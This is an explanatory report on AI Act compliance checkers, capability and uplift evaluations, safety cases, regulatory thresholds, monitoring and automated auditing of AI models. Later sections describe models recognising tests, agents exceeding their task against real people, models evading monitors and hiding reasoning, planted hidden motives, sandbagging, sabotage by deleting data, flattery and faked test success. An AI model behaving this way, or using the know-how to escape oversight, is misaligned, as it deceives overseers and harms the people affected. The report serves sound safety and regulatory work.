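Only Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI beat all three general-purpose systems overall in both modes. Their advantage came from shorter answers and better references, not from being right more often. With 110 questions, each correctness figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the top four are practically tied on that measure. The other three products performed worse than gpt-5.5 with a simple retrieval tool.

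Even the best systems failed to answer about one question in ten fully correctly. Some of those failures are debatable. The criterion that systems failed most often concerned an AI system that only organises information or removes duplicates for a use on the Act's high-risk list. Virgolin and colleagues required a clear statement that such a system is not high-risk, and marked "not necessarily" as wrong. But the prepared conversation in their hard mode explains that the exemption for narrow tasks does not apply to systems that profile people, which makes "not necessarily" defensible. They accept that this criterion, and a similar one for another question, may partly reflect the annotator's preference. One person wrote the answers and criteria and a second reviewed them, so nobody knows how often a panel of lawyers would have disagreed.

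The systems failed more clearly on the question about the contractor that ran a region's gas supply. In most attempts, they did not identify the rules on the duties of both providers and deployers (organisations that use an AI system). A contractor that relied on such an answer could overlook some of its obligations.

An AI model, gpt-5.4, marked the answers. A person reviewed 50 of its judgements, 35 on correctness and 15 on tone alone, and agreed with all of them. About half were chosen from cases where the model had failed an answer or given inconsistent marks. In two of the 50 cases, the model had given different verdicts in repeated runs, and agreement would have been 96% if the sample had included the other verdicts. The review is good evidence that the model applied the criteria as written, but it can't show that the criteria were right. The model might also fail to detect a false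 claim added to an answer that met every criterion.

The simulated user's objection slightly lowered the share of fully correct answers for the best products, but the unnamed model improved by nearly six points, apparently because the objection led it to revise poor answers. The user objected to right and wrong answers alike and never argued for a particular conclusion. A real company would object mainly to verdicts it disliked, so a tool that changes its answers when challenged would tend to become too lenient.

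The AI judge found the tone professional in 99.2% of its judgements, including nearly all those on the weakest systems, so a reader without legal training can't tell from an answer's style whether it is right. The answers may also go out of date quickly, because the questions cover the law as of 1 May 2026 and ignore the Digital Omnibus, which changed several deadlines less than three months later.

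### Twelve public compliance checkers

Many small companies will first encounter automated compliance through a free website. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) found 45 checkers and selected 12 that were public, reasonably popular and based on the final text of the Act. The European Commission runs one of the 12, and another had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Eight are questionnaires, two are chatbots and two analyse technical material such as model outputs or documentation.

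Most of the 12 help users find out which risk category applies, but far fewer deal with the duties that follow:

| Part of the AI Act | Checkers that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 10 |
| High-risk classification | 10 |
| Transparency towards the public | 9 |
| Risk management, data governance, human oversight | 5 each |
| Record-keeping | 4 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 4 |
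| Assessing the impact on fundamental rights | 3 |

None of the six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers covers the duties from risk management to cybersecurity. A few questions are usually enough to classify a system, but checking its data governance requires evidence about the data and how the company handles them. Omitting these duties is fair for a tool that promises only to classify systems, as long as users understand that classification is the first step in compliance.

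Tao and colleagues then invented six cases, including a banned system that reads employees' emotions, a high-risk tool for screening CVs and a spam filter. They ran each case through all eight questionnaires and collected 48 reports. The average report length ranged from 46 words for one questionnaire to 1,023 for another.

On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a word that signals doubt or a condition, such as "may" or "if", compared with 13% to 23% in the collections of scientific text that Tao and colleagues cite for scale. Legal advice often has to be conditional, so a high figure isn't necessarily a fault. But the reports often failed to identify which missing fact would settle the question, and they gave little practical direction. Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "need", 168 were not instructions, and most of those only stated a duty.

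Definite language does not guarantee accuracy either. The TÜV Risk Navigator had the lowest share of hedged sentences, at 34%, but it treats any real-time biometric identification as prohibited, when the ban covers only its use by law enforcement in public places. A private company with a lawful system would have to give a false answer to get past that question. Users who encounter this false positive learn to adjust their answers until they get the result they want.

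None of the 12 checkers appeared to test whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. One chatbot running on GPT-4o wrongly classified a system as prohibited, but correctly classified it as high-risk when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, the chatbot changed its verdict from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. The new verdict was right, but a company could use the same kind of objection to overturn a correct verdict.

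Tao and colleagues conclude that the checkers are useful only for early orientation and that relying on them may create a "false sense of compliance". These conclusions are reasonable inferences from the gaps in coverage, but they did not study how users react to the reports. They also did not establish the legally correct answer for every output, so the study gives no error rate for any checker.

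### COMPL-AI and the limits of a compliance score

One of the 12 checkers tests the AI model itself. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) translated the Act's broad principles into technical requirements and matched them to existing tests of language models. For the duty to resist cyberattacks, for example, they used prompts designed to make a model ignore its instructions. They ran up to 23 tests on each of 12 models, scored each test from 0 to 1 and averaged each model's scores. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average, 0.84.

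This avoids relying on a company's description of its model, but the score is hard to interpret legally. In an average, a strong result on one requirement can offset a failure on another, while the Act requires a provider to meet every duty that applies. Some requirements also have no adequate test. Guldimann and colleagues could not measure how well a model's answers can be explained, and they could not test a model by itself against the Act's principle of human oversight, because oversight depends on how people use the model.

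Every model got a perfect privacy score because the available tests could not detect memorised personal data in any of them. The score was therefore not a valid measure of privacy, but a regulator who saw only the score would think the problem was solved. Guldimann and colleagues warn that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that its results have no legal force.

Compliance tests also become outdated. ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI are replacing tests in *COMPL-AI* that have become too easy or whose questions may have leaked into training data, according to the project page. They also plan to cover the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Scores from the old and new versions are not comparable, even on tests with the same name, so a regulator would have to reset any legal minimum score based on the old version.

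### What the results justify

These studies support using the better tools to find relevant provisions, draft documents and spot gaps, with a person responsible for the outcome. Austria's telecommunications regulator, RTR, already treats its public chatbot about the Act this way. RTR's *AI Act Chatbot* describes the answers as initial assistance with no legal consequences.

The results don't justify presuming that a company complies because a tool approved its documents. Most of the test documents and scenarios were invented, and nobody had a reason to hide anything in them. When gpt-4.1-mini wrote about a system that violates the Act, its task was to include the violation in the description, but a company that wanted to pass would leave it out. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could manipulate their documentation to satisfy an AI assessor, but their benchmark doesn't test this.

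The studies of document readers also did not check whether a system matched its description. For example, a company might write that a careful trial found no sign that its model helps novices make pathogens. A tool may correctly judge that this statement, if true, meets the law, but it cannot establish from the text whether the trial was any good or ever took place.

Defenders of these tools can reply that much human compliance work has the same weakness. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that, among systems with uses on the AI Act's high-risk list, only biometric systems require outside assessment, and that providers of the others will in practice rely on internal control. Under internal control, the provider prepares the documentation and declares that its own system complies. If a lawyer would have read only that documentation, a tool that reads it equally well does no worse, and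 it may review more files more consistently.

That is a good argument for using tools to do the reading, but a weaker one for giving their verdicts legal weight, because a human assessor can do more than read. Compliance professionals interviewed by Marino and colleagues described long exchanges between lawyers, engineers and regulators, and assessors may also examine source code or interview staff. A lawyer who doubts a claim about bias can ask for the test results. None of these studies measured how often assessors do any of this or how many problems they find that way, so the value of the human process is uncertain too.

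Polished documentation has been at least weak evidence that a company put some work into compliance, but automation will weaken that evidence once any company can generate the documents in minutes.

A tool that reads documents checks compliance directly when the law requires a company to provide a document with certain contents. But when the law requires a system to be accurate, secure or open to human control, the tool assesses only what the company says about the system, so a regulator needs other evidence, including results from tools that examine the model directly.

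## What AI safety research can measure about AI models

AI safety researchers examine AI models directly, because regulators can't determine whether a company's model is dangerous using a tool that reads the company's documents. The main methods are capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, and uplift trials, which measure how much it helps people perform a task. Researchers also write safety cases, which combine such results into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

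### Capability evaluations

Evaluators start by choosing an ability that would change a decision if a model had it. Some developers name such abilities in advance in their safety frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training create and deploy a biological weapon. Evaluators write tasks that require the ability, run the model on them, and compare its score with a preset limit or with human experts' scores.

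The hard part of measuring a model's abilities is eliciting its best performance. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, because it refuses, or because the evaluators gave it poor instructions. Evaluators therefore try different prompts, supply software tools and, for a law about exporting weights, train the model not to refuse. Completing a task shows that the model has the ability, but failing shows only that these evaluators could not get it to succeed in the time they had. A company that hopes for a low score has little reason to keep trying, so a regulator should ask how hard the evaluators tried.

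Evaluations are fast enough for developers to run on every version of a model, but they usually test the model alone rather than a person using it. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. A novice with access to that knowledge would still have to ask the right questions and then do the laboratory work.

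### Uplift trials

Researchers run uplift trials to measure how much a model's abilities improve what its users can do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term because the word doesn't specify the study design, the quantity to estimate or the direction of the effect. A law has to define uplift more exactly. The pathogen law's 50% is a relative increase, so it would cover a model that raises a novice's chance of success from 2% to 3% as well as one that raises it from 40% to 60%.

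The first trials scored written plans. In a 2024 study for the research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two sets of plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and half of each group could use GPT-4 in addition to the internet. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, and neither increase was statistically significant. Both studies were small and tested models from 2023.

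*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a physical laboratory whether AI models help novices with biology tasks. It is the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI models. The other 77 could use both, including leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on tasks that model the process of making a virus. The researchers had registered the main outcome in advance, and assessors judged success without knowing participants' groups.

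Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval includes both 1 (no effect) and 1.5 (the limit in the pathogen law), so the legal result would depend on the burden of proof. A company that had to show the ratio was below 1.5 would fail, and so would a regulator that had to show it was above. If 6.6% of people without AI succeed, researchers would need about 1,090 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase.

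Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. These results suggest a modest benefit, but it can't be attributed to any one model, because participants could switch between three companies' products. A regulator deciding whether one company may export one model would need a trial of that model.

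The result may also soon be out of date. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials for one task but only 12 finished it, which suggested that lack of manual skill was the main obstacle. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used suitable materials and a suitable method, so success at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%, not the 21% implied by the original count. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial could find a larger effect.

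Results can be very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to a table in Gupta and colleagues' paper. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, so that part of the result comes from a very small sample.

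Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a much larger trial, with 527 participants. They tested a model before its release and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants with limited training in the relevant science wrote attack plans. Some had only internet search, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model, then used it to revise the plan the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing how the participants had produced them.

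Gupta and colleagues defined material uplift in advance. An improvement had to be statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons and equal at least 10% of the scoring range. It also had to appear both when people used the model to write a plan and when they used it to revise one. Only the radiological plans met this definition. Amazon then added safety training and updated its content filters, and the model fell below the thresholds in a retest.

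The same trial shows why a capability score can't replace an uplift trial. Experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the type of weapon, above the preset limit of 10% for all four types. A rule based only on whether a model gives expert-level instructions would have flagged all four, but the trial confirmed material uplift for only one. It may have missed uplift for the other three, because each group had only 35 to 49 people for each type of weapon. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts also had to guess which would have worked. The retest provides little evidence about the risks of exported weights, because buyers can remove both safeguards.

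*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing estimates from written tests and laboratory work, which measure different things. It also recommends reporting uplift separately for people with different levels of expertise. A state weapons programme may gain less from a model in relative terms than a novice does, but a small gain could matter more because the programme already has specialists and equipment.

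Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running trials about every six months to check whether benchmark scores still predict real effects. It identifies a shortage of skilled staff, especially in operations, as a bigger obstacle than cost. A regulator could use trials on that schedule to calibrate faster evaluations, then apply those evaluations to each new model as long as the calibration was recent.

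### Safety cases

No single study covers everything a regulator needs to know before allowing an AI model's release. A safety case brings the evidence together and explains how it supports the conclusion that the model is safe enough. British law has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since 1992, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to advanced AI.

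For the pathogen law, a company would begin by stating the decision, which is to export the weights, and the outcome it has to rule out, which is that the model has the listed ability. It would then break the conclusion into claims that someone can check:

- Evaluators removed the model's refusals and made a serious attempt to bring out its abilities.
- The model still scored below a set level on tests of virology knowledge and planning.
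- In uplift trials, models with scores below that level did not help novices by as much as 50%.
- Buyers could not cheaply train the model to exceed that level.

A reviewer can challenge each claim separately, which is much harder with a long report that concludes the model is safe. The last claim is probably the weakest, because a buyer can keep training the model for years after export.

Clymer and colleagues group the arguments by why a disaster would not happen. The AI system may be unable to cause one, outside controls may prevent it, or the system may be trustworthy enough not to cause harm even though it could. A fourth type of argument relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers. Under the pathogen law, the company has to rely mostly on the argument from inability, because it cannot control how exported weights are used or further trained.

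The structure also makes doubt easier to add up. If a conclusion depends on five claims, each with a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is about 23% when the claims are independent and could be as high as 25% when they are not. A case may therefore look strong at every step and still leave more doubt than a regulator should accept for a catastrophic risk.

Safety cases can fail badly when their writers already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the safety case's writers had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, treated the work as a paperwork exercise, and missed a serious fire hazard. A regulator can guard against this by assigning a separate team to find the strongest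 argument that an AI model is dangerous.

### Choosing the measure for a legal threshold

A regulator can't demand trials and safety cases for every model, so a law needs a simpler measure to decide which models require them. Legislators have mostly chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and counts later stages of training such as fine-tuning.

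A developer can estimate the computing power needed to train a model before training starts, and an auditor can check the amount used against hardware records. But computing power is a poor guide to what a model can do if some developers use it much more efficiently than others. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many had used considerably fewer.

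According to backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, the figure includes the later stages of training. A reply to the post pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed 10²⁶. If so, SB 53's general duties would apply to Anthropic as a developer. But the law's duty to publish a transparency report at release covers only models above the limit, so some of the most capable models could be exempt. The EU's lower limit should cover more of them, though how many is unclear from Anthropic's statement.

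Better software will keep widening this gap. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index and estimates how much of the improvement came from extra computing and how much from efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the efficiency gains at about sixfold a year. At that rate, about 15 months after a model was trained with 10²⁶ operations, developers could match it with only 10²⁵. Legislators could keep lowering the limit, but the law would then cover more and more ordinary models.

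A law could cover any model that exceeds either a limit on training computation or a set score on a fairly cheap capability test, so that it doesn't miss dangerous models that took little computing to train.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a different measure in November 2026. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. If the model gave probability *qᵢ* to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came in position *i*, then over *N* tokens

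perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *qᵢ*).

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

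Perplexity partly solves the efficiency problem, because it falls when a developer finds a better training method, even if the amount of computing stays the same. It also doesn't depend on questions that go out of date. But Kaplan objected that it doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as coding and receives rewards for good results. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, includes his comparison of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability, while o3 scored 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first even though it was the weaker model.

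OpenAI's own figures support the objection. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) observes that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Except for the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so perplexity may be more informative now than it would have been in 2024.

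Kaplan also thinks a limit would be easy to evade, since a developer could make a model's loss look worse while barely reducing its ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to some correct tokens, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch such an obvious trick but worry about subtler ones, and they note that Pachocki did not name anyone to judge disputes.

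*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that, for a common type of model, perplexity and accuracy can diverge even without cheating. Suppose one model always gives the correct token a probability of 45% and a wrong token 55%. Its best guess is always wrong, and its perplexity is 2.2 (lower is better). Another model gives the correct token a probability of 99% in four cases out of five and 1% in the fifth. Its best guess is right 80% of the time, but its perplexity is worse, at 2.5, because perplexity heavily penalises confident mistakes.

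Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier because flawed practice tasks can teach a model bad behaviour. He would also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit as part of a wider system, because it would slow progress and developers could improve the standard later.

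A rough measure can be enough for voluntary limits if companies cooperate in good faith. A legal threshold also has to work when they don't, and perplexity is too easy to manipulate to be the only measure it relies on. Perplexity seems more useful as a reporting requirement. If each developer reported its loss on the same private text, measured in a way that doesn't depend on how a model splits words into tokens, a regulator could anticipate a large jump in capability and order a full evaluation of the finished model.

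### Why a good score can mislead

Benchmarks become less informative as models improve. MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, distinguished well between models in 2020, when GPT-3 scored 43.9%. By 2025, GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, as Understanding AI explains. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, became unreliable for other reasons. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer useful. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

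Researchers respond by keeping questions secret, replacing them regularly and auditing the answer keys. A law can require an evaluation that meets these conditions and let the regulator update the questions and the pass mark.

Fresh questions don't help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate how likely each of a set of transcripts was to come from a test. Given one test transcript and one real one, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test higher about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that recognises tests could behave better during them, as Volkswagen's cars did when they lowered their emissions during tests, but recognition alone doesn't prove that a model changes its behaviour.

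Evaluators can build tests from real tasks and compare the results with the model's behaviour after release. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors give a model extra training to bring out any abilities its developer has hidden. This should work better for finding abilities than for predicting conduct, because training a model to behave badly reveals little about how it would have behaved without that training.

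Realistic tests can put people outside the test at risk. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents internet access during a test of their hacking ability, because a real attacker would have it. Some of the agents then went beyond their task and acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its work after tightening internet access and monitoring tests as they run. Such controls are necessary, but they may make a test less like real use and easier for a model to recognise as a test.

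Developers can also weaken a test of good conduct by training a model on situations that resemble the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) reports that doing this with older Claude models improved their scores on the test but not their results in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, and cut the model's own misconduct on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's intended values and on stories of well-behaved AI systems also helped. Some alignment training therefore carries over to quite different situations, but not yet dependably. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that such training "often generalizes poorly".

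A developer could report a real improvement on a conduct test even though its model would not behave better in actual use. The regulator should ask what the developer trained the model on, and give more weight to tests in settings that the training did not cover. This evidence matters most when a safety case relies on the model being trustworthy.

Arguments from control can rely on monitoring, which is becoming harder. Developers often use one AI system to watch another by reading its actions and its written reasoning. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make this possible are weakening. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. In simulated escapes, recent models were also more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor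 that could see only their actions. In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

These tests used artificial conditions and don't establish how often models evade monitors in ordinary use. They do mean that evidence about a monitor can go out of date. A monitor that caught 95% of bad actions by last year's model may catch far fewer by this year's, even if the monitor is unchanged. AISI's remedy is to track these properties in tests before each release. A regulator could require the same, and make approval of a safety case lapse if visible reasoning falls below the level the case assumed. Developers can also add other safeguards, including AI systems that audit models, but AISI found that other methods cannot yet fully replace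 visible reasoning.

The table matches each type of evidence to what a regulator can and can't learn from it.

| Method or measure | Question it can answer | Question it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Can this model do the task when evaluators try hard to make it succeed? | Does failure prove that the model lacks the ability? |
| Uplift trial | How much did the model help these people with this task? | How much will it help experts, or a later model help anyone? |
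| Safety case | Does the evidence support release in the stated setting, and on which assumptions? | Have the writers missed a danger altogether? |
| Computing threshold | Which models took the most resources to train? | Which models are the most capable or dangerous? |
| Perplexity | How much has a developer's pretraining improved? | What can the model do after reinforcement learning? |
| Conduct test | How does the model behave in situations like those in the test? | Will it behave the same way in unfamiliar situations, or when it believes nobody is testing it? |
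| Monitoring of reasoning and actions | Did the monitor catch the bad behaviour that testers provoked? | Will it catch a newer model that reveals less of its reasoning? |

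## How AI safety research tests automated auditors

Some AI developers already use AI systems to examine other AI systems. An automated auditor questions a model, runs tests on it and sometimes inspects its internal workings, then reports any faults, dangerous abilities or hidden aims it finds. Automated auditors can work much faster than people. One built by Anthropic holds hundreds of probing conversations at once. But when an auditor reports no faults, a regulator needs to know whether the model has none or the auditor missed them.

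### Planting a fault and counting who finds it

Researchers test auditors on models with known faults. One team trains a model to have a particular fault, and auditors try to find it without being told what it is. The researchers can then check the auditors' findings against the planted fault, much as technicians check an emissions monitor against a gas of known concentration.

In 2025 Anthropic gave this task to four teams of human researchers. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive involving reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe how the target was trained to have this motive in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Its training data included documents about a fictitious Oxford study claiming that all reward models share 52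 odd preferences, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so. To succeed, the teams had to discover that it was exploiting reward models' known errors.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams succeeded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success in these earlier audits depended crucially on access to the training data, where a search could find the fictitious study.

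Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three automated auditors from the same year. One tried to find the same hidden motive using chat, searches of the training data and tools that analyse a model's internal activity. It succeeded in 13% of attempts, partly because it tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Running many copies in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. If ten independent attempts each had a 13% chance, at least one would succeed 75% of the time. It would then be difficult to pick the right answer from several wrong ones, because in a real audit nobody knows the right answer in advance.

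Another agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had named. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most failures involved subtle or rare behaviours. The remaining agent searched broadly for anything worrying and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it produced. Anthropic had also used the hidden-motive model while developing the first agent, so that agent's results of 13% and 42% may be too high.

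### AuditBench

A test on one model can't show how well an auditor will do on others. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with 14 planted behaviours. One model always flatters the user, another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another writes programs that fake success on impossible coding problems. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, one more effective than the other.

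An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and another AI model decided whether any of them was right.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Planted behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| A tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
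| Automatically written openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Automatic prompts that made the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Automatic prompts that made the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools don't need access to a model's internal workings, but they do require the auditor to control the raw text that the model receives, including the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. A law that gave auditors access only to a company's public chatbot would rule out all three.

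Tools that read or altered a model's internal activity did worse overall, though some helped with particular behaviours. One raised the agent's success at finding a bias against AI regulation from one run in 16 to eight in 16, in models that had been trained on documents and then trained, by the weaker method, not to confess. Agents also neglected useful tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without the automatic prompts, the agent never used it.

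Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, but 22.2% for models trained on conversations and given the stronger training. A regulator can't know which group a company's model more closely resembles.

AuditBench measures missed faults but not false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. A run also counts as successful if any of ten guesses is right, which is generous because a regulator would have to investigate all ten. The agent made 896 attempts with each set of tools but was looking for only 14 behaviours. Even an auditor that found all 14 would show only that it misses at most about 19% of such behaviours.

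### Newer auditing tools and the access they need

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed a way to make a model describe its own faults. They trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, all from the same base model, and then trained a small add-on, the adapter, that makes such a model report what it has learnt. With the adapter, the agent identified 59% of the behaviours in AuditBench. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best method, but AuditBench's own figure for its best tool is 58.0%, so the improvement may be only about one percentage point. To use an adapter, an auditor needs the target's weights and many other models built from the same base.

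Their most relevant result for the pathogen law concerns sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability by deliberately doing badly on tests. AISI had earlier trained models to sandbag, and ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter, two of these models described sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses, compared with 15.8% for similar AuditBench models that did not sandbag. This is a useful warning sign, but it comes from only two models, and their descriptions didn't identify which abilities the models were hiding.

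Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the model with the hidden motive again, using a new tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Their paper, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that an agent with this tool found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. The translations sometimes contain invented details, so auditors have to check each translation by other means.

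Access to more training data didn't always help. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the fictitious study, did better than agents that could search all the data. The agents with full access assumed the problem came from later training and mostly searched the data from that stage.

These tests did not establish whether an auditor would wrongly accuse a benign model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include two benign models, alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor then had two hours to judge all five models. He classified every one correctly, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

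The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The benign models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Treutlein and colleagues believe the agent would have succeeded alone if the saboteurs had been compared with a released model. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, which made the task easier.

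### Calibrating AI judges

Most of these experiments also rely on an AI judge, a model used to check whether an auditor's report is right or whether a transcript shows bad behaviour. Researchers calibrate the judge by having people grade a sample of the same material, then adjusting the judge's instructions until its grades match the human ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues graded 22 audit reports by hand, tuned the judge to match their grades, and then kept its instructions unchanged for every run. For another task, two of the researchers graded 186 explanations and agreed with the judge on 97%.

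Agreement on the 22 reports is weak evidence that the judge is accurate, because the researchers had adjusted it to fit those reports. To measure its accuracy, they would need to finalize its instructions and then test it on new reports. A regulator should require this second sample, and it should include reports that are nearly right, since those are the hardest to grade.

AI judges also have known biases. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes earlier research which found that AI judges often agree with people but are influenced by the order of the answers and favour longer answers and their own. Researchers can check for the order effect by swapping the answers and asking again. Favouritism is harder to detect, because the judge's own answer may be better. *Who Judges Matters* describes studies that distinguish favouritism from a justified preference by using tasks with answers that researchers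 can verify.

### Why related models make the same mistakes

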